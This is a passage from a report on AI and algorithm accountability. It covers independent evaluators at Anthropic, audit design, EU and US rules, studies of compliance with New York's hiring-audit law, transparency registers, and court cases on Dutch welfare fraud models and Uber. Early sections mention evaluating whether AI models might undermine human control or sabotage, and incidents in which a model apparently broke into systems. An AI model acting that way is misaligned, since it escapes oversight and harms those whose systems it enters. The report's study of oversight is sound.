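*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that under the October terms Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. METR's record suggests that the power to redact matters more in practice than the power to veto. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but left it untouched. The November assessment lost most of its best evidence to redactions, probably because METR had seen much more that Anthropic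 considered secret.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that publishing evidence matters more than publishing a verdict. Cotra has carried out investigations for METR but wrote this in a personal capacity. The argument is that the risk of losing control of AI is poorly understood. An accountant can check a balance sheet against established rules, but AI companies make few safety claims precise enough to check, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Evaluators therefore have to make difficult scientific judgements, and other scientists need the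 evidence to challenge them.

Cotra also thinks published evidence would let companies copy each other's safety methods and make lenient evaluators easier to spot. If evaluators only deliver verdicts, a company can hire a lenient one without anyone being able to tell. Cotra accepts that perfect openness isn't possible. An investigation of an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face came close, but METR still withheld its prompts and code.

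### Who chooses the auditor and who pays

Gyges' other objections concern METR itself. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff. Two and a half people for eleven weeks is about half a year of one person's work.

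METR's reviews are the best evidence against the charge that Anthropic has captured it. METR rejected the argument in one risk report, called another far from adequate, and wrote that the public version of Anthropic's claim about acceleration was less informative than it could have been. It took no payment for the November assessment, although Anthropic provided its models for free, mostly for data analysis. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it does need access, which only the companies can provide.

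Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and Accenture's ordinary business includes helping clients use AI. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

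Other industries have dealt with this problem for decades. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audits in fields such as finance, health and the environment, and concluded that audits are unlikely to make anyone accountable without carefully designed institutions around them. After the energy company Enron collapsed, for example, American law changed how listed companies hire financial auditors. The company still pays, but a committee of independent directors appoints the auditors, the partner in charge has to change every five years, and a public board inspects the auditors.

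The strongest evidence on how to choose and pay auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how plants normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Those firms tended to report figures just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment, researchers randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the standard, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

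The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. It would also be hard to copy in AI. Anyone with the right equipment can measure a chimney's smoke again, but there is no comparable way to check an estimate of how likely a model is to be misaligned. Random assignment also needs many qualified auditors, and AI has only a few. There would be even fewer to assign if companies barred evaluators from working at two of them at once.

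Some parts of the design would transfer more easily. AI companies could pay into a common fund, and a public body could choose who inspects which company. A second evaluator could also recheck a sample of the first evaluator's work, including the redacted evidence, under the same duty of confidentiality. That would at least show whether two independent teams reached the same conclusion from evidence the public can't see.

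In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compare nine audit regimes and recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the safety-critical audits that require access to a model's internals. Private firms could handle black-box tests and checks of a company's governance and security, under public supervision. They estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff, while the team that Anthropic admitted in October has six.

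### Rules that are taking shape

Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a White House accord in September 2026 that included a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In December they agreed on deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that by 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim for an independent board committee to meet to review compliance.

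The commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work. The order of the deadlines is also a little odd, because the AI companies may have hired their safety auditors before the committee of independent directors meets. At a listed American company, such a committee appoints the auditor of the accounts.

The European Union has a stronger arrangement, at least in law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. It can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can also restrict a model's sale or fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In Bovens's terms, the Commission is a forum that the company didn't choose and that can impose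 consequences.

| Arrangement | Who appoints | Who pays | Access | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's funders | Similar to an employee's | METR's conclusions, with some evidence redacted |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic and Accenture both invest | Similar to an employee's | No settled standard for reports |
| White House accord | Each company | Presumably each company | Not in the published deadlines | Not in the published deadlines |
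| EU AI Act | The Commission | The Commission | Whatever it requires for the evaluation, including source code | No general duty to publish evaluations, and protection for trade secrets |

The Commission still needs people who can do the work, and with so few experts available, regulators and companies can easily end up relying on the same ones. METR, for example, provides technical assistance to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and has also carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

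American states have considered other designs. In California, Jerry McNerney's bill SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would help a developer defend itself against injury lawsuits. Another 2025 bill, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct. A register would make auditors easier to hold to account, but a company could still choose the auditor it expected to be most lenient.

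### What affected people get

People who depend on AI systems don't commission any of these audits, and the auditors mostly don't write for them. METR studies whether models could cause a catastrophe, which matters to everyone but won't help a union find out whether a chatbot gives worse advice about sick pay when asked in Polish. Amodei's proposal would have embedded evaluators check safety practices, incidents and alignment, but it doesn't mention complaints from the public.

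If asked, an embedded team would be well placed to investigate such complaints, because it could look for the same fault across many conversations and read what staff had written about it. A union cannot do either from outside. The team could then publish an error rate for each language. Those figures would be unlikely to reveal how to build a better model, so protecting trade secrets is a poor reason to leave this kind of question out.

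European law gives affected people a less direct way to complain than it gives businesses. A company that builds a product on someone else's general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office about the model's developer. A person harmed by the product can complain to a national authority, but has no right to see a confidential evaluation of the model. Under a scheme like SB 813, an audit could hurt that person's case, because the developer could rely in court on a certificate that the person had no part in and might struggle to challenge.

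The benefits applicant is even further removed from these audits. If the office scores her with its own small fraud model, none of these arrangements covers it. If its caseworkers use a commercial chatbot to summarise her file, an evaluator may have examined the underlying model for signs of sabotage, but not the office's instructions to it or its effect on her claim. She might benefit indirectly if inspections help to prevent incidents like the ones Anthropic disclosed, since a system that a model breaks into could hold her records. Anthropic says it notified all the affected parties. These were presumably the organisations that ran the systems, so people whose records were on them would have had to hear from those organisations.

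## Studies of whether disclosure and audit rules are followed

Much of what auditors see inside AI companies stays confidential. Another approach is to make organisations publish information about their systems, such as test results or an entry in a public list, so that anyone can use it. Several studies have checked what organisations did once they were required or expected to publish. In the best-studied case, New York City's law on hiring software, researchers found audit reports from about one employer in twenty, but couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law.

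### What the New York law requires

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It covers software that scores, ranks or classifies people who apply for a job or a promotion. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and its accompanying rules, an employer that uses such a tool must:

- have a bias audit of the tool by an independent auditor, no more than a year old
- post a summary of the results on its website
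- tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days ahead, that it will use the tool and what the tool will assess.

The city can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

The auditor doesn't have to look inside the tool. The law's main measure only compares how often people from different groups get through:

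impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In the city's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48.0%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0%). The impact ratio for women is 0.470 ÷ 0.480, or about 0.98. The auditor repeats the calculation for ethnic groups and for each combination of sex and ethnicity, which gives 23 ratios in all.

American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

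One of the ratios in the city's example is below 0.8. The tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, which gives them a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. Because ratios for such small groups are unstable, the rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically reasonable, but it means the smallest groups may learn nothing from the audits.

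### What 155 students could find

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested the law by asking 155 Cornell University students to search employers' websites and job listings as job seekers would. The students searched in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the findings and e-mailed the employers in case the students had missed something.

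| | Employers | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sends only to applicants. But the researchers drew their sample from a list that included employers they already knew had published audits, which may have raised the count. Most of the employers hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to shops or warehouses.

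The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit report, often without success. Of the documents they thought might be audit reports, only 31% were.

Job seekers who did find a report still couldn't use it to decide whether to apply, because none of the reports explained enough. The law also doesn't require employers to publish the same ratios for their human recruiters, who might be worse than the software. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer generally doesn't have to provide one.

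### Why an employer's silence is hard to interpret

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for when an organisation has published nothing and outsiders can't tell whether it has broken the rule. This happens here because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law covers a hiring tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

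Suppose two employers buy the same software. One gives the software's score 60% of the weight and an interview 40%, so it needs an audit. The other weights them equally, so it doesn't need one. An applicant can't see these weights, and the second employer could change them without telling anyone.

This makes it impossible to calculate a compliance rate. The students found that 14 of the 267 employers with jobs in the city had posted an audit. The compliance rate would be 88% if the law covered only 16 of the 267, but about 10% if it covered half of them.

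An employer that appeared to have posted nothing might also have no such tool, be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have put the report somewhere hard to find. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' e-mails, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. Another said it complied by choosing not to use these tools for jobs in New York. The law therefore affected how that employer hired, though nobody knows whether applicants are better off.

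Some employers may have had audits done without publishing them. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then declined to publish them. The auditors also thought many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fail the four-fifths rule. Yet almost all of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were above the rule's threshold of 0.8.

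Employers with the worst ratios have the strongest reason to publish nothing. The city could fine an employer at most about $547,500 for a year of daily violations, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the person suing.

### What the published audits leave out

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. Six people spent hundreds of hours on the search, partly because the city kept no central list and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, from about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

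Of these audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding that almost all ratios were above 0.8, because each audit contains many ratios. If 3% of all ratios were low and scattered at random, about half of audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one low ratio (1 − 0.97²³ ≈ 0.50).

The ratios themselves may be badly wrong. In 83% of the audits, the sex or ethnicity of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If the tool selected s of the n known applicants in that group, and x applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

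s ÷ (n + x) and (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

In the city's example, the tool selected 170 of 390 black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, so the published ratio of their selection rates is 0.84. That ratio leaves out 250 applicants whose sex or ethnicity is unknown. If all 250 were black, the ratio would be 0.51 if the tool rejected them all and 1.27 if it selected them all. Those assumptions are extreme, but Gerchick and colleagues found that in the real audits that gave the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on the worst assumption. The figure was still 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as the known ones.

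For tools that score applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median instead of selection rates, which can miss a disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00, meaning parity. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and eight of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

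The audit an employer posts may not describe that employer's own use of the tool, because the rules let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same one. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. When there isn't enough real data, auditors can use test data. At least one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results didn't show how the tool treats anyone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

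### Two complaints in two years

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement system ineffective. Hoodline (2026) reports that the department had received only two complaints about hiring tools.

Part of the reason was that complaints got lost. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer. Better phone lines would fix only some of this, because people can't complain about a tool they don't know about, and a rejected applicant who suspects one can't tell whether the law covers it.

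The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations, including some that concerned the auditor's independence or the data. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that the list of 32 came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) that had identified companies with published audits. A company that had posted nothing would therefore not have been on the list. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells these audits and had done about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

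The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The ones it declined included finding out why so few people complain and setting up a way to look for violations nobody has reported, the two steps that would have done the most to reach employers that disclose nothing.

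Enforcement may soon change. A bill introduced in 2026 would create an AI office within the department, with its own complaints portal. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more staff and a research division, and is paying closer attention to AI. Connecticut has adopted a law, based partly on New York's, that will take effect in October 2027. It requires employers to notify applicants but not to audit their tools for bias. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that legislators dropped an earlier requirement to give the main reasons for an adverse decision.

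### Model cards and the Transparency Index

AI developers had a norm of disclosure before they had legal duties to disclose. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card is a short document published with a model that describes its intended uses, how its developers tested it, how its error rates differ between groups, and its known limits. Two of the co-authors, Raji and Gebru, had tested gender-classification software as outsiders. With model cards, developers would publish comparisons of error rates between groups themselves.

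Many developers publish model cards but leave sections blank. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Weixin Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Developers were most likely to complete the section on training and least likely to complete those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation results. A union that wanted to know whether a chatbot works in Polish would need the sections on limitations and evaluation results.

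The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on disclosures that go well beyond a model card, covering how a company obtained its training data, how much computing power it used, how it tested the model and what it knows about the effects of the model's use. The researchers gather this information, score each company out of 100 and let it respond. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported much lower scores than a year earlier.

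| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers searched public sources |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Companies submitted reports |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 7 companies submitted reports; researchers searched for the other 6 |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but have little to gain from a high one. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, which makes good test results hard to trust.

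The fall from 58 to 41 exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour. The researchers had revised the questions, and in 2025 they also scored companies that hadn't submitted a report. But some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, for example, published its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, compared with 5 for Anthropic and 2 for Amazon, so the new questions alone are unlikely to explain the drop.

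A high score also doesn't mean that a company behaves well, since a company that fully described a badly tested model could outscore one that disclosed little about a good model.

### Public lists of government algorithms

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use, in which each entry resembles a model card in plainer language. Checking how complete a register is requires a separate count of the algorithms. The Netherlands Court of Audit made such a count for *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). It asked 70 organisations what AI systems they were using or trying out, and they reported 433. Only about 5% of these were in the Dutch public register, which was not compulsory at the time. The register has grown since.

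Britain's experience suggests that making disclosure mandatory helps. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard became mandatory for central government in 2024. By May 2025 there were 59 published records, 53 of them added by departments in the previous 12 months, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The total later reached 125. The *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* page on the OECD's AI website says that the government met its target, which was to publish a record by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March 2025.

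That target left out the public bodies attached to departments, as well as any tool that a department had failed to identify. City & State (2026) reports that New York City relies on its agencies to declare the tools they use, so the city's list of those tools has a similar weakness. Australian government bodies have had to publish AI transparency statements since February 2025, but ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) describes many of the statements as hard to find or uninformative.

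There is much less evidence about who reads these records. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* describes a British evaluation in March 2026 of how well the records increase public understanding and trust. The service analysed the records themselves, which could show whether they are clear but not whether any claimant has opened one.

Even so, if the benefits office published a record for its fraud score, a claimants' group would know that the score existed and could ask about its error rates. However, the British *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows exemptions where publication could harm law enforcement or help people to game a process. Both exemptions could easily apply to a fraud score. A benefits office run by a local council wouldn't have to publish a record at all, because the guidance encourages bodies outside central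 government to do so but doesn't require it.

### Seeing a system and holding someone to account

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford predicted many of these difficulties in *Seeing without Knowing* (2016). They argue that the ideal of transparency assumes that people who can see a system will understand it, and that people who understand it can make somebody change it. They describe ten ways these assumptions can fail. Disclosure may have no effect on people powerful enough to ignore it, for example, and an organisation can bury the important facts among trivial ones. Disclosure also tends to leave each individual to find the information, interpret it and act on it. Ananny and Crawford would rather examine how people, institutions and software together produce a result than look inside one component.

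The reply is that disclosure works through intermediaries who have the time and skill to use it. Few small shareholders study a company's accounts, but analysts and journalists do, and everyone else can use their conclusions. Wright and colleagues similarly write that Local Law 144, despite its flaws, has begun to build the capacity for compliance and for challenges from below.

For individual job seekers, the New York evidence supports Ananny and Crawford. Trained students struggled to find the reports, and the reports wouldn't have helped them much. The intermediaries did better. Researchers at Cornell and the ACLU found the published audits, the department used their work to choose which companies to review, and the Comptroller then showed how poor that review had been. All of this depended on employers publishing some audits. But it took more than two years and put pressure on the department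 rather than on employers. In 2025 Gerchick and colleagues still knew of no enforcement action under the law.

The Transparency Index shows what intermediaries can do without legal power. When its researchers asked companies for reports in 2024, each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions. A year later, most of the companies scored in both years had lost points, and the researchers could do nothing more than publish the lower scores. Raji and Buolamwini seem to have had more influence on the makers of gender-guessing software. They had measured the error rates themselves, so the companies couldn't hide a bad result.

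Intermediaries in New York would learn more if employers had less control over what is disclosed. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any tool that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how much weight employers say they give the result. The city could also require employers that use such a tool but think they are exempt to declare briefly in writing how they use it. An employer could still lie, but investigators would have a specific written statement to check.

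## Cases in which a decision system was forced open

New York's employers could mostly decide what to publish about their hiring tools. Sometimes a court, a reporter or an official gets an organisation to disclose more than it wanted to, and reports of these cases can reveal a lot about how a system worked. Readers can usually find out whether the organisation stopped using the system, but it is much harder to find out whether the people it had scored got anything back.

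### The right to an explanation

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets people find out what data an organisation holds about them and, if software made a decision about them, obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. A law that authorises such decisions must include its own safeguards.

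Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when a phone company refused a woman, whom the judges call CK, a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked about the assessment, the firm told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting" and sent her a score that made her look like a very good customer.

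An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the firm had not explained enough. The city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling declined to act, although the firm had disclosed nothing more, so CK went to court again. The new court appointed an expert, who wanted the firm to hand over its data about CK, its formula, her value on each factor and the ranges within which people got the same value. The firm would also have had to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check that it had used the formula.

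In February 2025 the Court of Justice confirmed that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation. The firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", briefly and in plain language, so that she can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The judges added that it might be sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is very close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

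For most people a plain explanation is more useful than a formula, but it is also harder to check. If the explanation is false, as CK had reason to suspect, a few plain sentences give her little to test it with. The Court's ruling on trade secrets, which came more than five years after she first won, partly solves this problem. A firm that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the disputed material to a court or the data protection authority, which decides case by case how much the person may see. A judge could therefore compare the explanation with the real formula even if CK never saw it. Austria had a rule that normally put trade secrets first, and the Court held that it conflicted with the GDPR.

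The right still has a large gap, because it applies fully only when software decides alone. The benefits office would point out that a caseworker opens every flagged file, so the right would not fully apply. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court narrowed the gap by ruling that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily. But a claimant would struggle to prove how heavily a caseworker relied on the fraud score.

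Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets someone who believes that a decision based on an AI system's output has seriously harmed them ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This applies even if a person made the decision. The article covers only uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing whether someone is eligible for public benefits, and an office could argue that choosing whom to investigate for fraud is not one of them. The start date for Article 86 was 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the rules for the listed high-risk uses until 2 December 2027, so the right may have little practical effect before then.

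Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation have required American lenders that refuse credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them. A lender can't just tell her that her score was too low. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so she may learn that her income was a problem without learning how much more she needed.

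The regulation's official commentary allows more than one way of choosing the reasons for a refusal. A lender can pick the factors on which an applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Suppose she gets 10 points for income and 20 for length of employment. If applicants who just passed averaged 20 and 25, the main reason is income. If all applicants averaged 15 and 35, the main reason is length of employment. The lender could therefore give either reason for the same refusal. Shapley values have the same weakness, since they also depend on the comparison population.

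### SyRI: a ban on a model the judges never saw

SyRI, short for "system risk indication", was a Dutch government system for finding people worth investigating for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. It linked up to 17 categories of data from different agencies and produced risk reports on individuals. The government used it only in what it regarded as problem districts. Nobody had to tell people about the risk reports on them, which could stay on file for two years.

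A coalition that included human rights and privacy groups sued in 2018, and a trade union confederation joined the case. They asked the court to stop SyRI and make the government disclose its risk models.

The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) records what the government was willing to reveal about SyRI. It gave points for each risk indicator, more for less probable ones, and picked out people whose total passed a cut-off. The government called this a simple decision tree. If that was true, SyRI was much like the points system for address changes and missed appointments, which anyone can check by hand. But the government kept the indicators secret, even from the court, because it thought people would adjust their behaviour if they knew them.

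The judges therefore couldn't tell whether the government had described SyRI correctly. They accepted that fighting fraud could justify some intrusion into private life. They found that SyRI might discriminate, though not that it did, and that nobody outside the government could verify whether it had dealt with the risk. Partly for this reason, and partly because SyRI could use so much data without an independent check beforehand, they ruled that the law behind it breached the right to private life. But they refused to order the government to disclose the risk models, noting that the claimants could ask an administrative court for that.

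Privacy First, one of the claimants, reports that several municipalities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 because of the lawsuit. The government did not appeal, but it said it would explore other uses of risk models in social security, according to Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory*.

In fact, similar profiling continued. *The Algorithm Addiction*, by Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that investigates such systems, describes documents showing that agencies had singled out dozens of low-income neighbourhoods. One risk indicator was being a single mother who had a baby while on welfare. The agencies also used a model from the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. The government resigned over that scandal in 2021. A young mother near Amsterdam told the reporters that investigators had searched through her family's laundry.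 The minister responded by announcing an external review.

Wieringa, in *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability*, applies Bovens's definition to the case and finds that accountability depended mainly on politicians noticing problems before SyRI was in use. When they failed to, other bodies found it very hard to correct the problems. The politicians had been warned six years before the court's ruling. In 2014 the Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation, wrote that it was difficult to think of any personal data that SyRI could not use.

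### Rotterdam's 315 facts about each claimant

From 2017, Rotterdam's welfare department used a model to help choose which recipients to investigate. *Rotterdam Risk Scores* explains that the model passed 315 facts about a person through 500 decision trees. Each tree is a short series of questions (is she under 30? does she have children?) that ends in a number, and the model combined the 500 numbers into one score. Anybody could read a single tree, but a fact that raises the number in one tree can lower it in another, so reading all 500 wouldn't tell a person much about how a particular fact affected her score.

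Reporters from Lighthouse and WIRED obtained the model after more than 100 records requests in a dozen countries. Lighthouse Reports (2023) writes that Rotterdam was the only city willing to share its code. The negotiations took a year, according to The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023), and the city released the training data by accident when officials sent the reporters charts whose source code contained it.

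With the model on their own computers, the reporters could change the facts about a person and see what happened to the score, which no claimant could do. The traits that affected the score included being a woman, being young, being a parent and not being fluent in Dutch, according to their account, which the Rainforest Journalism Fund carries. Caseworkers' opinions also affected it. The reporters cite a caseworker's note that a woman's "clothing, makeup, and/or hairstyle" were unsuitable for a job application. Ethnicity wasn't one of the 315 facts, but poor Dutch can act as a proxy for it. The city told the reporters that it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups too often, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

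Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* reports that Rotterdam had investigated thousands of people with high scores since 2018 and stopped the benefits of hundreds. Some of those people may well have broken the rules, since a biased way of choosing whom to investigate doesn't make every investigation wrong.

Rotterdam paused the model in 2021, after outside auditors warned that some of its data could produce biased results and that people couldn't find out whether it had flagged them. The reporters added the details two years later, so their work didn't end the model's use. A woman who had lost her benefits in 2019 could have used those details to challenge the decision, but only if she knew that the model had flagged her.

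Reporters seem to have had a more direct effect in a smaller case. The Dutch employment agency had phased out an old fraud scorecard in 2020, but some municipalities still had it inside other software. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* says that four of these municipalities promised to stop using it after the reporters asked for comment.

### Amsterdam's attempt to do better

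Amsterdam spent five years and, according to Lighthouse Reports, hundreds of thousands of euros trying to build a fraud model without these faults. The model, Smart Check, selected benefit applications for closer investigation. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, it used only 15 data points, compared with Rotterdam's 315, and an employee checked the applications it flagged.

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* recounts how the city followed nearly all the advice experts give. It chose a readable model over more opaque ones, hired consultants, and corrected the model when early tests showed ethnic bias. It also consulted a council of welfare recipients. The council sharply criticised the project, but the city went ahead with a pilot on real applications.

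After a records request, Amsterdam gave Lighthouse, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* several versions of the model and, according to Rainforest Journalism Fund material, data on how it had judged real applicants. The reporters' findings, published in 2025, showed that some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women, and that the model was no better than the caseworkers it was meant to replace. The city had already abandoned it as political pressure grew.

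This case bears only indirectly on Rudin's argument for readable models. Amsterdam's pilot compared a readable model with caseworkers, not with a black box, so it didn't test Rudin's claim about accuracy. It does show that a carefully built readable model can still produce unfair results. One possible reason is that the city trained the model on past cases, and the new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones.

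Amsterdam's applicants were luckier than Rotterdam's, because Amsterdam stopped after a pilot, while Rotterdam stopped after years of investigations. This shouldn't reassure the council of recipients much, because if the model had performed better than the caseworkers, Amsterdam might well have kept it despite the council's objections.

### Drivers against Uber and Ola

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola used the companies' software all day but couldn't see the reasons for its decisions about them. Uber's software matched them with passengers, helped to set fares and flagged suspected fraud. Ola's gave each driver a fraud probability score and could deduct money for trips it classed as invalid. Drivers from Britain and Portugal, backed by a British drivers' union, asked for explanations under the GDPR, partly to pool their data. They sued in Amsterdam, where both companies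 had subsidiaries that handled the data.

A lower court rejected many of the drivers' claims in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned much of that judgment. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed those decisions. The judges found that this review was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 of the GDPR applied. They also ordered Uber and Ola to explain automated decisions about work and pay, including the factors behind Ola's fraud score. Both companies had cited trade secrets, but the judges didn't accept this as a reason to withhold everything.

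If a caseworker approves hundreds of flagged files without ever disagreeing with the model, the benefits applicant could use the finding about symbolic review to argue that the model made the decision.

The drivers won mostly information, and they had to fight for that too. In October 2023 another Amsterdam court found that Uber still hadn't properly explained its decisions to two of the drivers, and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties. Few benefits claimants could go back to court to get an explanation they had already won the right to.

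### How such cases come to light

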